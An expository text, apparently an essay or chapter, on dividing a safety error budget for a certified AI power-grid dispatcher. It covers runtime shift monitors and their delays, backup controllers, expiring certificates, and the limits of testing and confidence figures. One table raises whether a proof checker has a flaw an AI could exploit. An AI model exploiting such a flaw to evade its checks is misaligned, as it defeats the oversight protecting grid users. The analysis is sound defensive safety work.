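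One test used the Mountain Car task. The proof assumed a gentle hill and a suitable combination of starting position and sensor errors, but the hill was steeper in about half of the 2,002 runs. The other test used a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has a one in three chance of a stuck fin. The monitors' combined confidence differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by an average of 12.9 percentage points for the car and 10.7 for the underwater vehicle. That was better than either monitor alone, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. Probabilities that are off by more than ten points can't support a claim about 0.2%, even though this calibration error isn't a miss rate.

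Ruchkin and colleagues also tried penalising overconfidence more heavily. The vehicle's monitor then stopped overestimating safety, but its average error rose to 31 points. The car's largest overestimate fell only from 18 points to 17.6. They suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as the final judgment on safety.

In their experiments, the rule that every missed change counts as harm was only slightly too cautious for both systems. When the assumptions failed, the car still reached the top in time in 18% of cases, and the vehicle stayed safe in 6%. But the researchers had deliberately looked for assumptions whose failure usually leads to an accident, so missed changes may cause harm less often on the grid.

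In 2022, Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a method that monitors the error rate itself. Engineers calculate an upper limit on the system's average error under validated conditions. After deployment, they keep updating a lower limit on its average error so far. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit has a stated probability of holding at all times simultaneously, so engineers can check it as often as they like without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

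The method needs to know which outputs were wrong, and such information is often scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model guess the missing answers and use a few true answers to correct its bias. In their tests, each step provided one case with a true answer and 15 without. They allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%:

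| Test | Error passes the limit | Alarm by Zhang and colleagues' method | Alarm from true answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, with increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model, with harder questions from step 200 | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) that uses no true answers raised no alarm during the image test. In the language test, better guesses at the missing answers, supplied by GPT-4.1, helped the method raise an alarm at about step 450.

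At five minutes per step, the delays of 160 and 220 steps would be about 13 and 18 hours. That might be soon enough to catch a slow decline in forecast accuracy, but it is too late for data centres, which can destabilise the grid in a second. The operator also couldn't monitor harmful blackouts directly, because the harm would be done by the time the first one was detected. It would have to monitor a substitute, such as how often a line is more than 1 °C hotter than the model predicted.

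Averaging errors since the start causes part of the delay. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 600 steps and then jumps to 15%, and the limit on the average is 10%. Even with perfect measurements, the average reaches the limit only after another 600 steps, or after another five years if the jump came five years in.

Timans and colleagues monitor the current risk instead. Their test works like a series of bets against the claim that the risk is within its limit. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, which grows after errors and shrinks after correct results. If the claim is true, the bets have no expected profit, and the wealth has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

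A long run of correct results can slow this test too. Suppose a fixed bet multiplies the wealth by 0.9 after each correct result and by 1.9 after each error. With the risk limit and δ both at 10%, four errors in a row trigger an alarm at the start, but after 100 correct results it takes 21. Timans and colleagues reduce the problem by adapting the size of the bet and using only a window of recent data, though a shorter window makes false alarms more likely. On satellite images of land-use changes over several years, their method had the shortest delays among the methods that controlled false alarms.

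The guarantee covers only false alarms. If the risk rises above its limit and stays there, Timans and colleagues prove that the alarm will come eventually, but they estimate a longer worst-case delay when the change happens later. Zhang and colleagues also guarantee a limit only on false alarms, not on misses. The budget must include the probability that no alarm comes *in time*, which the operator has to find separately.

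The operator can detect some changes without a statistical test. A thermometer shows whether the air is above 35 °C, and a register of connections shows whether a new data centre has joined the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues describe monitors of this kind for a self-driving car. These monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup if those assumptions are about to fail. A weather forecast could give the dispatcher's backup a day's notice of a heat wave.

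### When switching off is unsafe

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* suggests that a model whose error has risen too high may need to go offline for retraining. That is reasonable for an image classifier, but Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't be safely switched off on the road. They call for a trustworthy backup that can bring such a system to a safe state. A car can reach one by parking at the roadside, but on the grid someone has to keep supply and demand in balance for as long as the AI is out of service.

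In their driving example, the main system has to meet a full set of rules in the situations it was designed for. Outside those situations, a backup system has to meet a smaller set of core safety rules, using a world model that makes weaker assumptions. Similarly, a backup dispatcher for a power grid might ignore price forecasts, keep more power stations in reserve and never load a line above 70% of its rating. This would cost more, but the backup could tolerate larger errors in the cooling formula and the demand forecast.

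The budget should also include the backup's own risk. Suppose the backup runs for three months after a change and has a 0.05% chance of causing a harmful blackout in that time. With a 10% chance of a change, this adds 0.00005 to the yearly risk, bringing the total to 0.00035, slightly more than the share.

The change that invalidates the AI's model may also make the backup fail. If the data centres' sudden disconnection causes a harmful blackout under the backup in 1 of every 20 such changes, this alone adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the probability of harm, five times the harm bound. Engineers therefore need to test the backup under the changed conditions as well as those for which they validated the AI.

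A backup may be unable to prevent a blackout, however cautious its rules are, if the AI hands over the grid with every line near its limit and no spare power stations. The specification can forbid the AI from entering any state from which the backup could not recover. This makes dispatch more expensive every day but reduces the risk of each handover, including those after false alarms.

### Certificates that expire

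Some changes escape the monitor and stay hidden for years. For example, data centres that disconnect during voltage dips cause no trouble until a dip occurs. If the grid has a 10% chance of changing each year and the monitor misses 0.2% of changes, the probability that the grid contains an undetected change rises by about 0.0002 a year. After ten years it is about 0.002, twice the harm bound, even though the monitor's miss rate has not changed.

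Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for limited deployment periods addresses this. Suppose the operator has to renew the certificate every month, and each missed change would cause a harmful blackout at some point in the following year, with every moment equally likely. If the engineers find all missed changes at each monthly renewal, a change stays hidden for half a month on average, so about 1 in 24 causes harm first. A monitor with a 2% miss rate then contributes

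0.1 × 0.02 × 1/24 ≈ 0.00008

instead of 0.002. Together with 0.0001 for handovers, this fits the share. With quarterly renewal, the total would be about 0.00035, which is slightly too high.

Rerunning the verifier on last month's world model produces the same certificate, even if the grid has changed. Before each renewal, the engineers have to compare recent readings with the model's predictions, list new loads and market rules, and correct the model where it no longer fits. The assumption about timing may also be too optimistic, since a new data centre could disconnect on its first day.

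The operator can prevent some of these surprises by refusing to connect any large new load until engineers have added it to the model and renewed the certificate. This reduces the chance of an unannounced change, which is the only number in the calculation that monitoring can't improve. It doesn't help with changes that need no permission, such as thousands of households buying the same battery or traders learning to predict the dispatcher.

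An expiry date has an advantage over an alarm because the operator knows in advance when a handover may be necessary and can prepare extra reserves. But a certificate that expires during an August heat wave could force a handover when the grid has the least power to spare. How to spread the permitted risk over the successive periods is a separate choice.

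## Which error sources can be given a number

For the grid's deployment shift share, engineers can estimate the monitor's miss rate and the risk of a handover by staging changes, but the 10% yearly chance of a relevant change is a judgement. A regulator who sees only the combined 0.0003 can't tell how much of it comes from tests and how much from judgement.

### Four tests for a share

Each share of the error budget needs an event defined clearly enough that two people with a complete record of the year should agree on whether it happened. "The line was more than 1 °C hotter than predicted" is clear enough, but "the model was inadequate" isn't, because people could say that of any year that ended badly.

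Interpreting a probability as a frequency also requires something that repeats. This can be a sampling process, such as drawing simulated years from the world model, or a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases. The choice of class can determine the estimate. The dispatcher is both a grid control system and a program with a machine-checked proof, and these two classes may have very different failure rates. The closest class, AI dispatchers with certificates, has hardly any members.

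A smaller share of the error budget needs stronger evidence. By the rule of three, supporting the verifier's share of 0.00005 takes 60,000 independent trials without a failure. A high final confidence can also hide weak evidence, so in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare an expert's confidence in a claim before and after seeing the evidence. One of their measures is the base-10 logarithm of the later confidence divided by the earlier one. An expert who moves from 50% to 90% scores 0.26, which they consider lukewarm. An expert who starts at 99% can't score above 0.0044, because their confidence can rise by only one more percentage point.

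Finally, a limit based on a failure-free record depends on people noticing failures. Suppose investigators connect only one in ten deaths during power cuts with the cut, because doctors put most of them down to heart failure. Then 3,000 years without a recorded death would support a limit of 1 in 100 per year instead of 1 in 1,000. Failures can also be missing from the sample itself. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a case from the Second World War, when American planes returned from combat with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the engines nevertheless needed armour more, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. A survey of grid operators who use AI dispatch would similarly leave out those who stopped using it after a near miss.

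### The verdict on each term

None of the five terms falls wholly into one category, so the table divides each of them:

| Term | Measurable | Measurable under assumptions | Judgement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified residual | Forbidden outcomes in simulated years | The worst case over a set of models, if the verifier covers the whole set | Nothing, once the engineers have fixed the model |
| World-model error | Random errors in line ratings and other constants | Errors in states the AI brings about, if the tests covered those states | Effects that the model leaves out |
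| Specification gap | Past injuries during permitted kinds of power cut | Future injuries of this kind, if the AI's cuts resemble past ones | Hazards nobody has listed |
| Verifier unsoundness | Hardware failure rates, and false certificates accepted in a planted test | False certificates accepted in use, if they resemble the planted ones | Whether the proof checker has a flaw that an AI could exploit |
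| Deployment shift | Missed alarms and failed handovers in staged changes | The same failures in real changes, if those resemble the staged ones | How often the grid will change in ways nobody staged |

Only the certified residual passes all four tests without relying on judgement. A formula defines the event, engineers can simulate as many years in the world model as their computing power allows, and the simulator records every forbidden outcome. A run of 30,000 simulated years without a forbidden outcome would support the share of 0.0001 with 95% confidence, but only within the model. Each of the other four shares, which together make up 0.0009 of the 0.001, depends partly on something in the last column.

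The specification gap is the hardest to give a number, because the dispute over the broken hip has no defined event to assign a probability to and an unlisted hazard has no records. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who helped create one of the first methods for formally specifying software. Jones wrote that whether a specification does something useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument".

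### When the argument itself may be flawed

A tiny calculated risk doesn't make the last column unimportant. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the event that the argument is sound. Then

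P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two adds one in a million to the total risk, which is then about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

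Ord and colleagues use retractions of biomedical papers to estimate roughly how often arguments fail. The raw rate is about 6 in 100,000, but one statistical model estimates that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Even 1 in 1,000 slightly exceeds the 0.0009 that the four error sources share, though biomedical papers are a poor reference class for a power grid's safety case. If the dispatcher's safety case had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the second product would stay within 0.0009 only if the chance of a harmful blackout given such a flaw were at most 9% per year.

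Ord and colleagues divide flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the result. Hospital studies suggest that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. On the grid, flaws of theory and model count as world-model error, and flaws of calculation mostly as verifier unsoundness. The dispatcher's argument can also fail through a specification gap, which has no obvious place in their scheme because nobody disputes that the destruction of the Earth is harmful.

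Their main case is the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the planet. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, physicists calculated that the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap. The physicists had relied partly on the Earth having survived cosmic rays hitting it, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. They calculated a corrected limit of 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original.

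The 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, mentioned a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. It objects that the chance that such a figure is wrong is far greater than the figure itself.

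Ord and colleagues reason that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the second product must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They found no argument for a figure that low. They do praise the analysis for combining three arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they don't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they are dangerous. And if they are both stable and neutral, the survival of very dense stars shows that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

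Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the average risk is still about one in 10 million.

The formula is a theorem of probability, so only its inputs can be disputed, and P(*X* | not *A*) is the hardest to defend. Black holes may still be harmless even if a proof of their harmlessness is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to use for P(*X* | not *A*).

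The worst-case formula for the grid's limits is the special case where P(*X* | not *A*) is 1. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, uses a lower value. If 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight and the other 10% have one of 1 in 100, a passenger who knows nothing else about a new type should accept an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000.

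Strigini then explains why regulators like "backup claims", which would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. If the manufacturer can also show that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 even when the main analysis is wrong, the passenger's limit falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the backup claim is wrong for a tenth of the bad types, the limit is about 1 in 9,000, still much better than the 1 in 1,000 without a backup claim. The grid's independent protective equipment would support a claim of this kind.

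### Counting the flaws

A stronger main claim barely lowers such a limit, so *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) recommends that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have proved wrong, and how badly. Such a count would provide a reference class for estimating P(not *A*).

Formal verification has at least one well-known count. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once, whose developers had proved important properties of them. Through code review and testing they found 16 bugs:

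| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified program to the operating system, files and network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. Most of the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proof relied on an assumption that the surrounding software didn't meet. The researchers built a toolkit for testing these boundaries, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

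The count doesn't support dividing the error budget into 69% for the connecting code, 19% for the specification and 12% for the tools. The researchers were looking for bugs, so the totals depend on where and how hard they looked, and a missing requirement is harder to spot than a crash. The count also lacks a denominator, such as hours of operation, that would turn 16 bugs into a failure rate, and it doesn't give the probability that a bug harms anybody. Its categories don't match the grid's either. A wrong assumption about the network could count as world-model error or as verifier unsoundness, depending on whether the engineers had included the network in their world model.

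The count does show that errors of all three kinds occur in systems built by experts in verification, so an operator who enters zero for any of them needs a good reason.

A second search could give a rough total. Suppose another team, working independently, found 12 bugs in the same systems, and 8 of them were among the original 16. That would suggest the first team had found about two thirds of all the bugs, for a total of about 24. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch. But the method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. The bugs that matter most are the ones both teams are likely to overlook, and they make the estimate too low.

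### What testing can reach

Two papers from 1993, one by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and the other by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, explain why engineers can't simply test a whole system until they know its failure rate. As Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the result, if all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the best prediction is that it has about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing.

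The 50% follows from treating every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. After *n* years without a failure, the chance of *m* more failure-free years is *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half when *m* equals *n*. The grid operator would need 999 failure-free years to be 99.9% sure of getting through the next one. Catastrophic failures in a commercial aircraft must be limited to about one in a billion hours. Demonstrating this directly would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running day and night.

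Butler and Finelli also considered using redundancy to reduce the testing needed. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the versions fail independently, each version needs only modest reliability, which can be tested. But confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as confirming those rates for a single program.

Aircraft are nevertheless very safe, and they do get certified. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers start with confidence from the design and its analysis. If they are, say, 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, then *n* hours without a failure can justify expecting about 10*n* more failure-free hours. Regulators also start by needing assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, rather than for the fleet's whole life. That experience then supports the next step, so 10,000 hours of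 testing might be enough to begin with. The 95% that the testing builds on is still a judgement. A dispatcher could start this way on a small part of the grid, but a single region would accumulate experience far more slowly than a fleet.

The tests must also be independent, or engineers must allow for the possibility that they aren't. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters. One is the overall probability of failure, *x*, and the other is the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. The probability of *n* successes in a row is

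(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If a system fails 1% of the time and its failures are independent, λ (the chance that one failure is followed by another) is also 1%, and the system has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests. If failures cluster so that λ is 99%, the chance is about 89%. Such clustering is quite plausible for a dispatcher that acts every five minutes, since a wrong forecast can persist for eight hours. A thousand correct decisions in a row would then be weak evidence of reliability. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

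### How older industries divide the problem

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems such as emergency shutdowns. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. Random failures, such as relay contacts wearing out, happen at unpredictable times, but records from thousands of similar relays give a failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, software or operating instructions, and it recurs in every copy of the product whenever the same conditions do.

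The standard has four safety integrity levels. At level 3, a protective function that rarely has to act may fail on average between once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 demands. Engineers calculate the contribution of random hardware failures and compare it with that target. The standard addresses systematic faults through methods such as design reviews and particular kinds of testing, with stricter requirements at higher levels. It doesn't require engineers to state the probability that the design contains a fault.

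Civil aviation treats complex software similarly. Developers may claim the required reliability because their design and checking were thorough, without statistical proof. Bloomfield and Rushby count 71 objectives in the DO-178C guidelines for the most critical programs. In the mailing-list exchange *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, Jones (2025) quotes the safety specialist Peter Ladkin's view that statistical evaluation can't positively establish the reliability required at levels 2 to 4, though it can show in hindsight whether a system achieved it, usually after years or decades of operation.

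Nearly all of the grid's error sources, from a wrong cooling formula to an unsound proof checker, are systematic in this sense. If the operator strictly followed the older standards, it would assign probabilities only to hardware faults such as worn relays and failing processors, and cover everything else with prescribed methods. That may be a sensible way to build the dispatcher, but it leaves most of the risk without a figure in the sum. It would be worse to assume that completing the checklist makes the probability of error zero. The aviation record suggests that prescribed methods can work well, but aviation refined them over decades of accident investigations, and AI dispatch has no such history.

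Nuclear regulators distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in risk analyses. Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of a quantity in the analysis, such as how often a type of pump fails to start, and analysts describe it with a probability distribution. Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as operators' behavior in an emergency. Analysts often repeat the calculation with each plausible model. Completeness uncertainty concerns sources of risk that the analysis leaves out.

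US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance further divides completeness uncertainty into known and unknown omissions. If analysts know what they have left out, such as accidents during refuelling, they can calculate a cautious limit or show that the contribution is negligible. They can't do either for risks they haven't thought of. For those risks, regulators rely on safety margins and defence in depth, several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same assumptions. They treat the calculated risk as one input to the decision.

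The grid's relay settings are a source of parameter uncertainty. The chemical works was an unknown omission until somebody thought of it. It then became a known omission, which the engineers could bound. Much of the judgement column covers omissions that are still unknown. A nuclear analyst would probably refuse to give these a number and would instead ask what protects the public if the analysis has missed something.

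### Whether to number what nobody can measure

The grid's regulator still has a limit of 1 in 1,000 and has to decide whether the dispatcher meets it. One option is to give every error source a number that expresses a degree of belief. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) defines confidence as the strength of an expert's belief that a claim is true. By this definition, an expert can be 99% confident that a proof checker is sound, even though the 99% doesn't come from sampling. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough, contested probabilities on the grounds that there is no alternative when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is also a choice. Words can be worse than numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials understood "fair chance" differently.

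Bloomfield and Rushby formerly recommended a "sum of doubts", which combines such beliefs into a total. Even then, they thought the absolute values meant little and used them mainly to compare arguments. They also noticed that removing a whole branch of an argument, including its evidence, raises the calculated confidence in the conclusion. For example, an operator who forgot the specification gap would report 0.00085 instead of 0.001, which would make the dispatcher look safer.

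The total also depends on how the claims combine to support the conclusion, and an assessor who picks the wrong rule for combining them can make a weak case look very strong. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, three supporting claims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. If the conclusion needs all three and nobody knows how the doubts are related, adding the doubts guarantees only 55% confidence in the conclusion. If the claims offer independent protection against the same concerns, the confidence is 99.7%.

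The issue has come up for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), where Barrett and colleagues examined a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. Assessors were 48% confident that monitoring would detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day, 81% confident that staff would then revise the safety case in time, and 56% confident that they would take the system offline within a further day. The doubts add up to more than 100%, which leaves zero confidence in the claim, while multiplying the three confidence figures gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that 22% is exactly right here, because each step presupposes the one before and the assessors' figures already reflect this. Either way the claim is weak, and detection appears to be the weakest step. Rough beliefs are good enough for that kind of judgment, but they would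 be of little use for telling 0.0009 from 0.002.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, distrust such figures altogether. They examined 12 proposed methods and found examples with implausible results for nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example to build on, and one had an example that didn't suit the purpose. In one of their examples, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence on one of them is very bad. The method still rates the safety claim at 0.765 on a scale from 0 to 1, because good evidence on the other hazards hides the problem. Merging 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or its evidence, lowers the rating to 0.079.

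Another method rated the safety of a system at 90.0% when confidence in the completeness of its hazard list was 99.9%, and at 86.4% when that confidence was 0.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people should calculate only if they first judge the argument logically sound, so they would reject a case with such a doubtful hazard list without calculating anything. Their new method also multiplies by the confidence in the list, so 0.1% confidence in the list would leave less than 0.1% confidence in safety.

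The grid's sum avoids some of these faults. A single bad term raises the total by its full amount, so good terms can't hide it. Splitting a hazard into two that can't both happen leaves the total unchanged. But Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the inputs that the methods need, and this objection applies fully to the grid, because correct addition doesn't improve an expert's guess about an unlisted hazard. They respond to the claim that decision-makers have no alternative by arguing that a number can be riskier than a verbal judgement of the same quality, because people trust it more. They suggest testing whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems given low confidence really have more accidents. A method that always reports "medium" would pass the first test but fail the second.

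An operator who distrusts single figures can give intervals or sets of probabilities. Salako and Zhao ask experts only for beliefs they can justify and report the worst result consistent with them, as the worst-case formula does. But if the operator can honestly say only that the specification gap is between 0.00001 and 0.002, the grid's total is between 0.00086 and 0.00285, and a cautious regulator has to refuse the dispatcher. The ends of the range also need evidence, because if nobody can rule out any value, the range is 0 to 1.

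The most limited option is to publish only the conditional guarantee. The operator would state that the probability of a forbidden outcome is at most 1 in 10,000 per year if a list of assumptions holds, without giving numbers for the assumptions. Everything in such a statement has evidence behind it. But the people living on the grid bear the whole risk, whether or not the assumptions hold, and many readers would mistake the 1 in 10,000 for the overall probability of harm. Bishop and colleagues object that leaving out doubt about the claim deprives decision-makers of an important way to catch errors.

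The operator can publish the sum and still respect most of these objections by marking which figures are measured, which depend on an assumption and which are opinion. The regulator can then see, for example, that 0.0001 of the total comes from the certificate and that the rate of unforeseen changes is one group's judgement. These labels don't improve the judgements, but they let anyone who disagrees with one substitute another figure and check whether the dispatcher still passes.

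### A dispute about guarantees short of certainty

In 2024, Andrew Dickson criticised advocates of guaranteed-safe AI for believing that strong proofs could effectively guarantee a zero failure rate for complex AI systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, where the requirement is a quantifiable limit on the probability of failure. A verifier without a formal proof can also qualify if its estimates converge at a known rate. Martinez Suñe added that stating the goal clearly helps people assess how far current methods fall short of it, even if the most ambitious version proves impossible.

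Martinez Suñe is right about what the paper proposes, since the formal definition permits any limit the regulator chooses. Dickson answered that weak limits would be of little use against the most serious threats. If a DNA synthesis machine produces a dangerous pathogen even 1% of the time, a single failure could be catastrophic, and malicious users will try to cause one. Dickson also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would be nearly as hard to obtain as one close to 100%, because both would need very detailed models of the AI and its surroundings.

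For ordinary accidents, Dickson's demand seems too strict. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per year on harmful blackouts would be useful to a regulator, although it is far from zero. The point about malicious users is harder to answer, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. If the DNA machine wrongly accepts one request in a million, that failure rate is meaningful for random requests, but someone who has found the request that works will succeed every time. The engineers would then need a proof that covers every possible request, or a judgement about how likely anyone is to find the flaw. The grid has the same problem if traders or hackers search for inputs that mislead the dispatcher, and any number of ordinary days without a failure would not be enough to rule out that risk.

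## Setting the size of each share

The certificate uses 0.0001 of the grid's harm bound, and the operator can divide the remaining 0.0009 among the four error sources in any shares that add up to that total. An equal split of 0.000225 each is simple, but it ignores that some errors take far more work to reduce than others.

### The cheapest split

Suppose that reducing source *i* to a share *e*ᵢ costs *c*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ, so that halving the share doubles the cost. The operator wants the lowest total,

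*c*₁/*e*₁ + *c*₂/*e*₂ + *c*₃/*e*₃ + *c*₄/*e*₄,

with shares that add up to a fixed budget *E*. Enlarging a share slightly saves money at a rate of *c*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ² per unit of probability. If this rate is higher for the world model than for the verifier, the operator can lower the total by moving a little of the budget from the verifier to the world model. At the cheapest split no such move helps, so *c*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ² is the same for every source. Each share is therefore proportional to the square root of its cost factor:

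*e*ᵢ = *E* × √*c*ᵢ / (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + √*c*₃ + √*c*₄).

The lowest total cost is (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + √*c*₃ + √*c*₄)²/*E*, whereas an equal split costs 4(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄)/*E*. With cost factors of 100, 25, 4 and 1 and a budget of one unit, the two splits compare as follows:

| Source | Cost factor | Equal share | Cost | Cheapest share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-model error | 100 | 25% | 400 | 55.6% | 180 |
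| Deployment shift | 25 | 25% | 100 | 27.8% | 90 |
| Specification gap | 4 | 25% | 16 | 11.1% | 36 |
| Verifier unsoundness | 1 | 25% | 4 | 5.6% | 18 |
| Total | 130 | 100% | 520 | 100% | 324 |

The most efficient split uses about 38% fewer resources than an equal split. With four sources, the saving can approach 75% if one source accounts for nearly all the resource use, and it disappears if all four require the same amount.

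For the grid's error budget of 0.0009, the rule gives shares of 0.0005, 0.00025, 0.0001 and 0.00005, at a cost of 360,000 units. The operator's original shares, chosen by judgement (0.0004, 0.0003, 0.00015 and 0.00005), would cost 380,000 units, or 6% more. A roughly sensible split gets most of the saving, which helps because nobody will know the cost factors precisely.

The formula *c*/*e* suits evidence from failure-free trials, since a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. For other kinds of work, the effort grows differently as the limit gets lower. If each extra check cut an error tenfold for a fixed amount of work, the best shares would be proportional to the factors *c* themselves, and the world model would get 77% of the budget. If halving an error took four times as many measurements, as with the random error of an average, the best shares would be proportional to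 the cube roots of *c*, and the world model would get 46%.

The calculation also makes two assumptions that are often false: that work on one source of error leaves the others unchanged, and that enough money can make any error as small as the operator likes.

### How control engineers divide risk

Engineers who plan a vehicle's path often set a chance constraint, a limit on the probability of a crash anywhere along the way. The exact probability is hard to compute, so they use the union bound to divide the limit among time steps and obstacles. Each share determines how wide a safety margin the vehicle must keep from that obstacle at that time step.

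Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, explain why equal pieces are wasteful with the example of a racing driver. Driving close to the wall at a corner shortens the path, but driving close to it on a straight gains nothing. A good driver therefore takes most of the permitted risk at the corners. Their method for finding such a division, called iterative risk allocation, works like this:

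1. Divide the limit equally and compute the cheapest plan that respects the resulting margins.
2. Wherever the plan's actual risk is below its share, reduce the share part of the way towards the actual risk.
3. Distribute the freed risk equally among the points where the plan runs right up against its margin.
4. Compute a new plan, and repeat until the cost hardly changes.

The second step never rules out the current plan, and the third only adds to the plans available, so the cost can't rise from one round to the next. The method may still stop before reaching the best division. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams tested it on 237 random problems. Its average cost was slightly lower than that of a standard optimisation method, and it took about a third of a second instead of nearly half a minute.

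Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, compared equal and optimised shares in 100 simulations of a vehicle that had to get round a randomly placed obstacle with a failure probability of at most 0.01. With equal shares, the average failure probability was 0.00022, about 2% of the limit, and the average cost was 0.726. Optimising the shares raised the failure probability to 0.0095 and lowered the cost by 7%, to 0.672. It also increased the time needed to compute a plan from 0.4 to 25 seconds.

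Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, got a similar result for a simulated spacecraft docking with another. The risk limit was 0.03, and the true risk was 0.0123 with equal shares and 0.02998 with optimised ones. Optimising the shares lowered the cost function only slightly.

In both experiments, equal shares left a large hidden safety margin, and optimisation used nearly all of it for a modest gain. That is reasonable if the model is right. But suppose a single constraint carries all the risk, and the real disturbances are normally distributed but 20% larger than the model assumes. A calculated risk of 0.0095 becomes about 0.025 and breaks the 0.01 limit, while a calculated risk of 0.00022 becomes about 0.0017 and stays well within it. An operator who optimises the shares should restore some of the lost margin.

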